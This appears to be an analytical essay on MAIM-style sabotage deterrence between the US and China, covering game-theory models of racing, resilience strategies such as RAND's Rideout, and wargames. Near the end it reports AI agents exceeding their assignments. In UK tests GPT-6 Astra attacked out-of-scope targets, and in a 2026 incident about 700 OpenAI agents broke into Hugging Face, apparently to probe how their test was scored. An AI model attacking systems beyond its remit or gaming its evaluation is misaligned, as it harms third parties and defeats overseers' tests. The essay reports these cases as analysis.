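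Real saboteurs would probably not attack at a constant rate. If they saved their harshest threats for a recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, the earlier stages of a project would be fairly safe. Suppose a project has 18 months of ordinary development followed by six months of recursion, and rivals attack only during the recursion, at 20% a month. The project's chance of survival is about 30%. Halving the recursion raises that chance to about 55%, while halving the ordinary development leaves it unchanged. A red line at recursion would remove one reason to hurry ordinary research but add a reason to hurry the recursion, the stage that humans supervise least.

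Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects a similar pattern for a different reason. If two states can reliably monitor each other, he argues, neither has to rush while both are far from success. But monitoring can also show one state that its rival is about to deploy a powerful system, and that state may then launch an unsafe system of its own before it loses everything.

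### Hardened, hidden and dispersed projects

Delaney considers whether the United States might absorb Chinese attacks and continue in hardened underground data centres or through distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. He also notes that a government that expected sabotage, and expected to give in to it, might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Similarly, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor.

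Hardening would slow a builder down at first. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a protected data centre can take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, so a site that would normally take 18 months would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. Hardening would also use up research money and, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, confirm rivals' suspicions. Rivals would probably notice the excavation years before it protected anything, and would have a reason to attack while they could.

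A state could avoid some of this delay by racing in ordinary data centres while it built protected ones. Its rivals would then face a deadline, because sabotage would get harder on a date they could roughly predict.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a dilemma over security for an American project to build superintelligence. If foreign spies can get into the project, the rival can steal its results and keep pace, but if security keeps them out, the rival may turn to military force. Strict security might also put off talented researchers, and it would probably concentrate the work in a few guarded places, where a single attack could do more damage.

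Distributed training would address the missile problem if it worked at the necessary scale. In the simplest version, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine the changes to the model's weights. The obstacle is the amount of data they have to exchange. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, one exchange involves two terabytes, which would take about 160 seconds to send over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second. Sites that made an exchange after every ten-second step of training would spend 94% of their time waiting, but exchanging once every 500 steps would reduce that to about 3%. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that a method of this kind, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training on small language models while communicating 500 times less.

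Companies had already begun to spread their largest training runs over a few sites. Google said in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its best model, across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometres apart, so that both could work on the same training job. Satellites can still find buildings this large. Training on many small, scattered machines lagged far behind. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on computers on three continents, using roughly one six-hundredth of the computing that Meta had used for its largest Llama model that year. The technique has probably improved since then, but the evidence that a frontier project could be spread over a few large sites is much stronger than the evidence that one could be hidden.

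Dispersal also protects a project only if the project can carry on after losing a site. Suppose that sabotage knocks out any given site at a rate of 10% a month. A project at one site has a 30% chance of lasting a year. If it runs across five sites and needs all of them, its chance falls to about one in 400. If it can continue with any three of the five, and repairs damaged sites every month, its chance rises to about 91%. That figure assumes that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently, but sites that work on the same training run share software, so one piece of malicious code might reach all of them.

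Katzke and Futerman concede that better distributed training, or algorithms that need much less computing power, would make superintelligence harder to control by treaty. The same developments would weaken MAIM.

### Competing for AI that can hack and defend

A threat of sabotage might also make capable AI more valuable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a large project could use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software that even a well-resourced state would struggle to break in. A saboteur would want equally capable systems to find those flaws first. Both sides would therefore have a reason to stay at the frontier even if neither wanted dominance, because a state that fell behind could lose the ability to threaten its rival and protect itself.

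How strong this pressure would be depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, measures this with a ratio:

*extra insecurity from one more unit of offensive AI ÷ insecurity removed by one more unit of defensive AI*

An extra unit of AI helps the defender more when the ratio of attacks caused to attacks prevented is below 1, and helps the attacker more when it is above 1. In the model, offensive AI at first only makes attacks more effective. Once the defender has invested too, it also makes the defender's AI less effective, and the ratio rises as the defender invests more. Suppose an extra unit of offensive AI initially causes eight more successful attacks a year and an extra unit of defensive AI prevents ten, a ratio of 0.8. If the next units cause nine and prevent six, the ratio is 1.5, and a defender who looked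 safe has to keep spending.

The model covers cybersecurity in general, so it does not show that states would speed up their search for superintelligence. They might build specialised hacking tools instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that cyberattacks have seldom caused severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. A government might conclude from that record either that it needed much better AI to make its threats work or that it should rely on missiles.

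### AI as a security emergency

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that most states would rather see into and have leverage over each other's projects than enter an all-out race that each side treats as a national security emergency. But threats of sabotage could create that emergency. Officials who wanted to move faster could cite a foreign government's open plans to attack American companies as a reason for secrecy, military control and shorter safety tests.

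In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the United States and China were in a race of this kind yet. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and between leading laboratories, and many developers published their models' weights. They feared that a country could start the race by acting as if it had already begun. Its rival would see more reason to hurry and might wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was impossible.

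A threat of sabotage could have the same effect under their definition of racing, in which a state refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its competitors. An observer who sees a country sabotage a foreign data centre cannot tell from that act alone whether the country is enforcing a limit on everyone or helping its own project get ahead.

The saboteur's own behaviour may therefore matter more than its declarations. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own. If China offered to hold back too, American leaders would find it easier to accept a slowdown, and could present it as a response to their own worries about safety.

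An emergency might also begin outside AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turned into a war. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem much less far-fetched than in peacetime.

### The case that threats slow both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as a form of racing, even though racers also try to hold each other back. They argue that if each side can credibly threaten the other, both slow down. They think this could leave more time for research on controlling AI and for laws and treaties, which governments cannot speed up much. If AI develops at half the speed, researchers have twice as long to study each generation of models, and to use it in their work, before the next one arrives.

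Several earlier points support them. Hardening delays the builder and uses up resources. A faster project needs more chips, electricity and construction, all visible from outside, so it may well provoke enough extra sabotage to cancel the benefit of moving faster. Barnett and Scher likewise think that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative development, and that a regime of threatened sabotage would probably be safer than an international arms race.

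The slowdown would not last indefinitely. Algorithms and chips would keep improving while the largest projects stood still, and the computing needed to reach any given level of capability would fall. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100 units of computing today and that states sabotage any site with more than 50. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, a developer could train the system at a permitted site after one year and at a site half that size after two. To prevent this, the states would have to keep lowering their limit, which would cover more and more ordinary businesses.

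Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that a long standoff could encourage AI to seek power, because each state would train its systems to favour it strongly and to outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy. They add that states would train AI to favour their own interests even without a standoff, so the extra danger is uncertain. Overall, they cannot say whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk from uncontrolled AI.

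Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also illustrate how a standoff that rested on missile threats alone could turn into a war. In their example, a government notices that its rival is hiding its most advanced work, wrongly guesses that a particular data centre is running the dangerous project, and fires missiles at it. This could happen even if only some rivals lacked the skill for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger in a country such as Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. Successful hardening would thus remove the mildest forms of sabotage first and leave the most dangerous.

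Threats of sabotage seem more likely to have slowed the projects of 2026 than to have sped them up, because those projects depended on a few huge sites that took years to build and that rivals could watch. Acceleration becomes more plausible as builders learn to disperse or protect their work, and near the end of a project, when finishing a few months sooner may be enough to escape an attack.

### Racing as a problem of trust

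Formal models can show which assumptions produce these results, though most of them leave out sabotage. Katzke and Futerman model two players, the United States and China, each of which either refrains from building superintelligence or races to build it. Each gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to refrain as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

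With these payoffs, a government needs only a little trust in its rival to refrain. If it thinks its rival will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should refrain if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

This result depends mainly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even a state with no competitor would risk war, losing control of its AI, and a takeover of its government by the few people running the project. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. If it were worth 12, the government would race however much it trusted its rival, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A credible threat of sabotage lowers this payoff, so in their model it favours restraint.

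They assume that states care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Even such a state may race if it does not trust its rival. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If American sabotage could cut the 20% chance to 10%, the two options would be equally dangerous, and any further reduction would favour waiting.

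Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work in stages. They start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept, then adjust them for the risks of a race, and finally for their doubt that the winner would dominate the world:

| What happens | Payoff to a state, in the advocate's view | After adding the risks | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
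| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. If its rival refrains, a state gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and a government with any doubt about its rival would still choose it. If sabotage cut the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, a government would hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the 50% should not be taken as an estimate.

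### When the prize seems unlimited

A broader objection is that MAIM has no stable outcome. In this argument, each state can develop AI moderately, pursue superintelligence, or attack its rival's project. A nuclear war is certain to be terrible for both sides, but superintelligence might bring anything from extinction to almost unlimited wealth. If a state treats the prize as infinite, any chance of winning it outweighs any finite loss. To such a state, pursuing superintelligence always looks better than moderation, and attacking a rival who pursues it looks better than doing nothing.

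This argument depends almost entirely on the prize being infinite. Sabotage that succeeded 99.9% of the time would be enough to deter the state in the earlier example that valued the prize at 1,000, but it would not deter any state that valued the prize as infinite. A government that allows for infinite benefits should arguably allow for infinite harm from extinction as well, and then the calculation gives no answer.

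The claim that there is no equilibrium is also too strong. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Every game with finitely many players and options and finite payoffs has at least one, although the players may have to choose at random. The more serious possibility is that, in equilibrium, the players race and sabotage each other.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, reaches a similar result with a model in which the players are again the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

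Invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the other country does, and both end up with 1. In this game, countries routinely use sabotage to get ahead, whereas under MAIM a state that stayed below the red line would be left alone. The result depends on the assumption that a country gains by sabotaging a cooperative rival. If retaliation or lost trade reduced the saboteur's payoff from 4 to 2, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium too.

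Root then adds to the model "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, since players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish betrayal. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

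### Shared danger

Tan's model shows why a shared danger may not be enough. Two states compete to deploy advanced AI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe. The payoffs are

*deploying first = chance of safety × prize − chance of catastrophe × harm − cost*

*letting the rival deploy = −chance of catastrophe × harm*

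Suppose that the system has a 60% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 50, each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and deployment costs 10. Deploying first is worth −20 and letting the rival do so is worth −40, so each state rushes to deploy a system it expects to be harmed by. If each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the payoffs fall to −60 and −80. The gap is still 20 because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

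In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worth −20 and waiting would be worth 0, so the state would wait. A larger catastrophe would make it more reluctant to attack.

The pressure increases if each state believes its own AI is safer. If a state gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%, deploying first adds a benefit of 20 (the 20-point difference multiplied by the harm of 100). Under this assumption, a state that worries more about catastrophe has more reason to hurry.

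All of this assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who look at an earlier stage, when both sides can still decide whether to race. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from uncontrolled AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

Tan does not include sabotage, but adding it changes his main result. Suppose that a state that waits can stop its rival's deployment with probability *q*, without loss to itself. In the first example, waiting is now worth −40 × (1 − *q*), which is better than −20 once *q* passes 50%. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 200, waiting is better once *q* passes 25%. The danger no longer cancels out, because the state can reduce it through sabotage, and a worse catastrophe now strengthens the case for waiting. This is the most favourable case for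 MAIM, since it ignores retaliation and assumes that the sabotage comes in time.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any moment. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

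Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both move only as fast as safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both do better at the slower pace once that risk exceeds 5% a year. But neither will necessarily hold back just because both would benefit. Fudenberg and Koh find that, among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, racing is an equilibrium at low risk and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk either can be an equilibrium, so much depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

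The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot sabotage each other, but one finding bears on projects that hide to avoid sabotage. In an extension of the model, each company's progress stays secret for a fixed time before its rival can see it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. For example, a company that gains a month on its rival for every month it races alone would lead by a month if the rival noticed after a month, but by a year if secrecy delayed discovery for a year. Threats of sabotage that drove research into hiding could therefore weaken restraint even if nobody carried them out.

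## 2026: resilience, restraint and what states have done

To the extent that MAD kept the peace, it did so because each country could absorb an attack and still retaliate. MAIM requires every country to leave its AI projects open to attack. In 2026, RAND researchers published two strategies that return to the idea of surviving an attack. Both would make a country hard to cripple, and neither relies on threatening a rival's AI.

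### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to wait until the warheads have landed to retaliate, which a country can safely do only if its forces are secure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the phrase to the arrival of AGI. Mueller had been one of the RAND critics who objected that MAIM gives a state no reason to stop. He and Frelinger worry that countries could enter an all-out race because they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win that race or slow it down.

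Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack could not easily halt its progress. It would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly and could tempt a rival into aggression.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, gives more detail, though it is one reader's summary and may not match RAND's wording. By its account, the measures include hardening, dispersing and duplicating infrastructure and protecting key staff. Two new bodies would support these measures: a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad.

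Resilience reduces the advantage of being first by making second place less bad. Suppose a government values being first at 100 and being second at −100. Racing would raise its chance of being first from 40% to 60%, but would add risks of accident and war that it counts as a loss of 25. The higher chance is worth 0.2 × 200, or 40, so it races. If good defences raised the value of second place to −20, the higher chance would be worth only 0.2 × 120, or 24, which is less than the loss of 25, so it would not race.

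American defences would limit both what the United States could lose and what China could win, since a lead over a country that can still defend itself is worth less. But they would not reduce China's fear of an American victory, which depends on China's own defences. An American strategist who takes the idea seriously should therefore want China to be resilient too, much as Schelling thought Americans should welcome Soviet missile submarines.

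Resilience also makes preventive attack less attractive. In the earlier example based on Debs and Monteiro's work, a government that feared a loss of 100 attacked once it was 30% sure of the danger. If resilience cut the feared loss to 40, the government would have to be 75% sure.

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* finds a contradiction in how the strategy treats intelligence. RAND faults MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is near AGI, yet the new intelligence centre would have to spot dangerous AI early enough to prepare for it. This objection seems too strong, because a weapon that an army has tested or deployed is easier to detect than a better algorithm. A false alarm would also do less harm under Rideout, where it leads to unnecessary spending on defence, than under MAIM, where it can lead to an attack on a harmless data centre.

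The critique is more persuasive when it argues that, if AI began to improve itself quickly, riding out the transition might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". In the earlier example of a tenfold recursion, a lead of seven months grew to almost six years. Defences built against the weapons of 2026 might not work against what the leader could design by then. The follower would still have its nuclear weapons, which are probably its best protection in the first months of such a lead. So Rideout makes most sense if military power shifts slowly enough for the follower to adapt.

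### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr does expect it to shift slowly, and his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, depends on that more openly. He argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD because it would institutionalize the first strikes that secure retaliation had ruled out.

He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and suggests that Washington make this official doctrine. The two governments could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to create biological weapons. Each would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

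Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. He would add better intelligence on China's progress, on accidents and on misuse, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. The largest element is resilience. The country would hide, disperse, harden, duplicate and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure. It would also protect its power and water systems, greatly improve its cybersecurity, and prepare people and institutions to keep working when systems fail. He wants it to keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect an AI-assisted attack to go unpunished.

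The promises and the defences support each other. A promise not to attack offers little assurance if the country making it would gain by breaking it, but a country that knows an attack on it would fail has less need to trust the promise. The promises could in turn make the defences look less threatening.

### What MAIM would forbid

Both strategies would harden AI projects, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to avoid. Their concern is reasonable, because a project that is harder to sabotage is a better investment. In the earlier example of a project that cost 10 and offered a prize of 100, an 80% chance of sabotage left racing worth 10. Hardening that cut this chance to 10% would raise the value of racing to 80. The state would then be indifferent between racing and not racing only if its rivals defended themselves well enough to reduce the prize to about 11.

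Protecting data centres therefore increases the incentive to race, because bunkers make a project more likely to succeed. Making power grids able to withstand an attack and keeping submarines hidden reduces that incentive, because success becomes less useful to whoever achieves it. Only the bunkers conflict with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain exposed. A government could meet that requirement and still adopt the wider measures that Mazarr recommends.

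But exposed projects carry the danger described earlier, that builders will rush to finish before somebody attacks. Hardening would remove that reason to hurry. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on why a government is racing. Protection should calm a government that mainly fears others will overtake or attack it, but would help one that wants to dominate them.

### Resilience that looks like a bid for dominance

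A rival cannot see which of these motives lies behind a new bunker. This is an example of what Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own safety can make others feel less safe. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes this dilemma worse because outsiders can see little of its progress. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes the same point about Rideout. Beijing could take American hardening as preparation for a breakout or as a sign that Washington expected a confrontation.

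How alarming a bunker looks depends partly on how many other countries build them. Imagine that a rival starts out 20% sure that a state is seeking dominance, and that 90% of states seeking dominance would harden their projects. What the rival should conclude after seeing construction begin varies with the behaviour of merely cautious states:

| Share of cautious states that harden | Rival's estimate that the builder seeks dominance |
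|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 80% | 22% |

A rule against hardening would put the world near the first row, where a state that protected itself against thieves would look like an aggressor. If hardening were normal, it would cause little alarm, but rivals would lose a useful warning sign, because states seeking dominance would look like all the others.

Hiding a project is harder to justify than hardening it, because inspectors can visit a hardened data centre but not one whose existence is secret. This is a weakness in Mazarr's plan, which recommends concealing parts of the AI infrastructure while being open about American intentions. Kreps thinks uncertainty causes miscalculation more than capability does. She would even prefer fast progress that rivals can observe, through signs such as published test results and the scale of training, to slow progress in secret. If she is right,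 each hidden site would undo some of the reassurance Mazarr wants to offer.

The countermeasures in the Rideout strategy need a similar distinction. Equipment that shoots down drones over an American base threatens only those who attack it. A better missile defence, or a sensor network that can find submarines, would also protect Americans, but it would weaken China's ability to retaliate. The ABM Treaty's limits reflected this difference.

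Resilience may also help a country to get ahead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers a world in which AI accidents are routine, and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound into a decisive one. For example, if accidents held one economy's annual growth to 8% and another's to 5%, the first would be about a third larger after ten years, assuming that they started level. Jackson is mostly concerned with accidents, but the backups and spare capacity that help a country cope with them would also help against sabotage. A rival would therefore be right to think that these measures made the country a stronger competitor, even if the country had no aggressive intent.

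### Whether restraint would last

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models the problem of keeping promises of restraint as AGI approaches. Two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, they choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

A simplified calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a government would gain 20 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, after which its rival's response would reduce that gain by 5 a month until AGI arrived. With twelve months left, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 5 × 12, or 30, so the government complies. With six months left, the expected penalty is only 15, so it cheats. The punishment would be too short to deter it, even though the chance of being caught is the same. A penalty that continued after AGI arrived would help. If being caught also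 reduced the government's share of the later benefits by 15, the expected penalty at six months would be 22.5, enough to make it comply.

The model's second deterrent is fear of the catastrophe that a reckless project might cause. This fear restrains a state that expects to suffer from it too, but RAND finds that it does not stop every kind of cheating. To be deterred from cheating to get ahead, a state has to expect to be detected.

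Oversight at home has to come before any of this, because a government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot prove to a foreign government that they are complying. RAND recommends registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and compulsory incident reports. It also suggests helping a rival to set up such a system, because an agreement is only as feasible as it looks to the side that has more to lose from openness. Most of these measures would make AI projects easier to find, so they fit MAIM's inspections better than Mazarr's advice to conceal.

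Some analysts doubt that China would keep an agreement. NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. It predicts that rules on AI would do little to reduce the rivalry and would hold back the United States more than China.

This is a good reason to be careful about any limit on AI development that relies on foreign courts or regulators. It is a weaker objection to the promise Mazarr proposes, in which both countries agree not to attack. Neither would have to give up any AI, and the United States would still have its defences if China broke its word. But covert sabotage is hard to prove, so a country that kept the promise might never be sure that the other was keeping it.

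Resilience also does little to address one of the dangers behind MAIM, since a country whose data centres can withstand any attack may still lose control of the AI inside them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) say that benefiting from AI requires both stability between rivals and an arrangement for living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their own affairs. They think each depends on the other, since nobody will have time to build such an arrangement during a war.

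### What players do in wargames

No country has yet faced the decision that MAIM describes, so researchers have asked people to act it out in a RAND game called Breakwater. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the designers want to know when competitors in the AI race would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The designers allow that a player might attack either to keep its rival from reaching AGI first, as MAIM assumes, or to secure a lead for itself.

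RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which is about as much as a few games can support. If players never attacked in six games, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). Even a perfect estimate of that rate would only describe how people act in a game, where they know that no one will die.

The older game Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the game's developers' conclusion that the companies generally end up in a race and often assure governments that they care about safety while privately giving it a lower priority. The developers also concluded that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.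 This somewhat supports the prediction that states would attack, and the warning that they might do so late and violently. The developers relied on the experience of the people who had run 43 games, so "sometimes" is not a measured frequency.

RAND has also run a large series of shorter exercises called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 plays of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each play lasts two hours, so a session has roughly 13 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that in one scenario, players who believed AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response and were ready to cut short the government's usual procedures to get it. Frelinger and Mueller worry about this link between belief and aggression, though people already inclined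 to be aggressive may also find the belief more convincing.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. In the fictional scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe another exercise, about attacks by AI systems, in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Participants concluded that the most useful preparations had to be in place before the crisis, and they wanted resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of cyberattacks and a detailed plan.

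These results favour resilience, but the players were acting as American policymakers. They could say whether better defences would have made them feel safer, but not how Chinese leaders would react to those defences.

Players' instructions can matter as much as their weapons. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. When the models chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one country more tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, it turned to nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations. The two designs differed in several ways and the new game was run only a few times, so nobody can say yet which difference was responsible. Designers of AI-race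 games face the same difficulty, because a player told to win the race may attack only because of that instruction.

### What the governments say they want

The US and Chinese governments have both said they want to lead in AI. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in it President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also published a global action plan in July 2025 that called for international cooperation on AI and its regulation.

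Neither statement is a declared bid for superintelligence. The American plan is largely about factories, exports and the use of AI in government and business, and the Chinese goal dates from before modern chatbots. But a foreign intelligence service looking for evidence of a bid for dominance would find the word "dominance" in an official American document. It would therefore be hard to base a red line on a government's stated aims.

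The clearest attempt by one state to slow another's AI has been economic. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China responded by putting more money into its own chip industry, not by attacking American data centres. The restrictions seem to have made progress harder for China and self-reliance more urgent.

### Theft, war and sabotage

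Governments and their agents have targeted AI companies mostly to copy their work. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While involved with technology companies in China, he had taken confidential files about the computers Google uses to train its AI. Such a spy has a reason to want the foreign project to continue, since a stopped project produces nothing new to steal. A rival with good access to a project may therefore be less inclined to sabotage it, which is one argument for not securing everything.

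Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the Perry World House collection that the leading companies are years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state attackers, a judgement he takes from independent experts at RAND. This supports MAIM's claim that AI projects are exposed, and it means the Rideout strategy would have to build resilience from a low level.

Data centres have also been hit in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a site in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted banking and other services in the region. The sites provided ordinary cloud computing in countries that host American forces, and Iran was firing at many other targets there. The strikes showed that a state at war may target data centres, but they were not an attempt to stop anyone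 from building superintelligence.

Sabotage with that purpose would be harder to recognise, and neither government would have much reason to publicise it. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how much covert sabotage takes place, though it is more reliable for missile strikes on frontier AI sites, which nobody could conceal.

### AI as a means of attack

Of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, AI has changed cyberattack the most. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level in its scheme for cyber risk and one that none of its earlier models had reached. It had first treated a model as "High" only seven months earlier. Models like these can carry out many steps in an attack without a human expert, so an attacker can work faster and against more targets at once. Defenders can use them to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit.

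Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, raised concerns about control as well as skill. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The tests were simulated, and a real network might have detected or stopped the attacks.

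This result complicates the case for MAIM, because covert sabotage belongs low on the escalation ladder only if it stays limited. A state that used an AI agent to corrupt one training run could not be sure that the agent wouldn't also damage a hospital or bank on the same network. AI may therefore make sabotage more likely to succeed but also more likely to cause damage beyond its target.

An accident in July 2026 showed how this might happen. During a test of their hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early in the year, Mazarr had predicted that the first of a series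 of serious AI incidents could come within months, and that some would involve AI acting on its own.

Relying on AI also exposes armed forces to new kinds of attack. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines attacks that disrupt or manipulate AI in military systems and critical infrastructure. It warns that proposals for governing AI rarely consider such attacks. A country that put AI in charge of its defences to become more resilient would also have to protect that AI.

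### The incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The governments planned another exchange by November.

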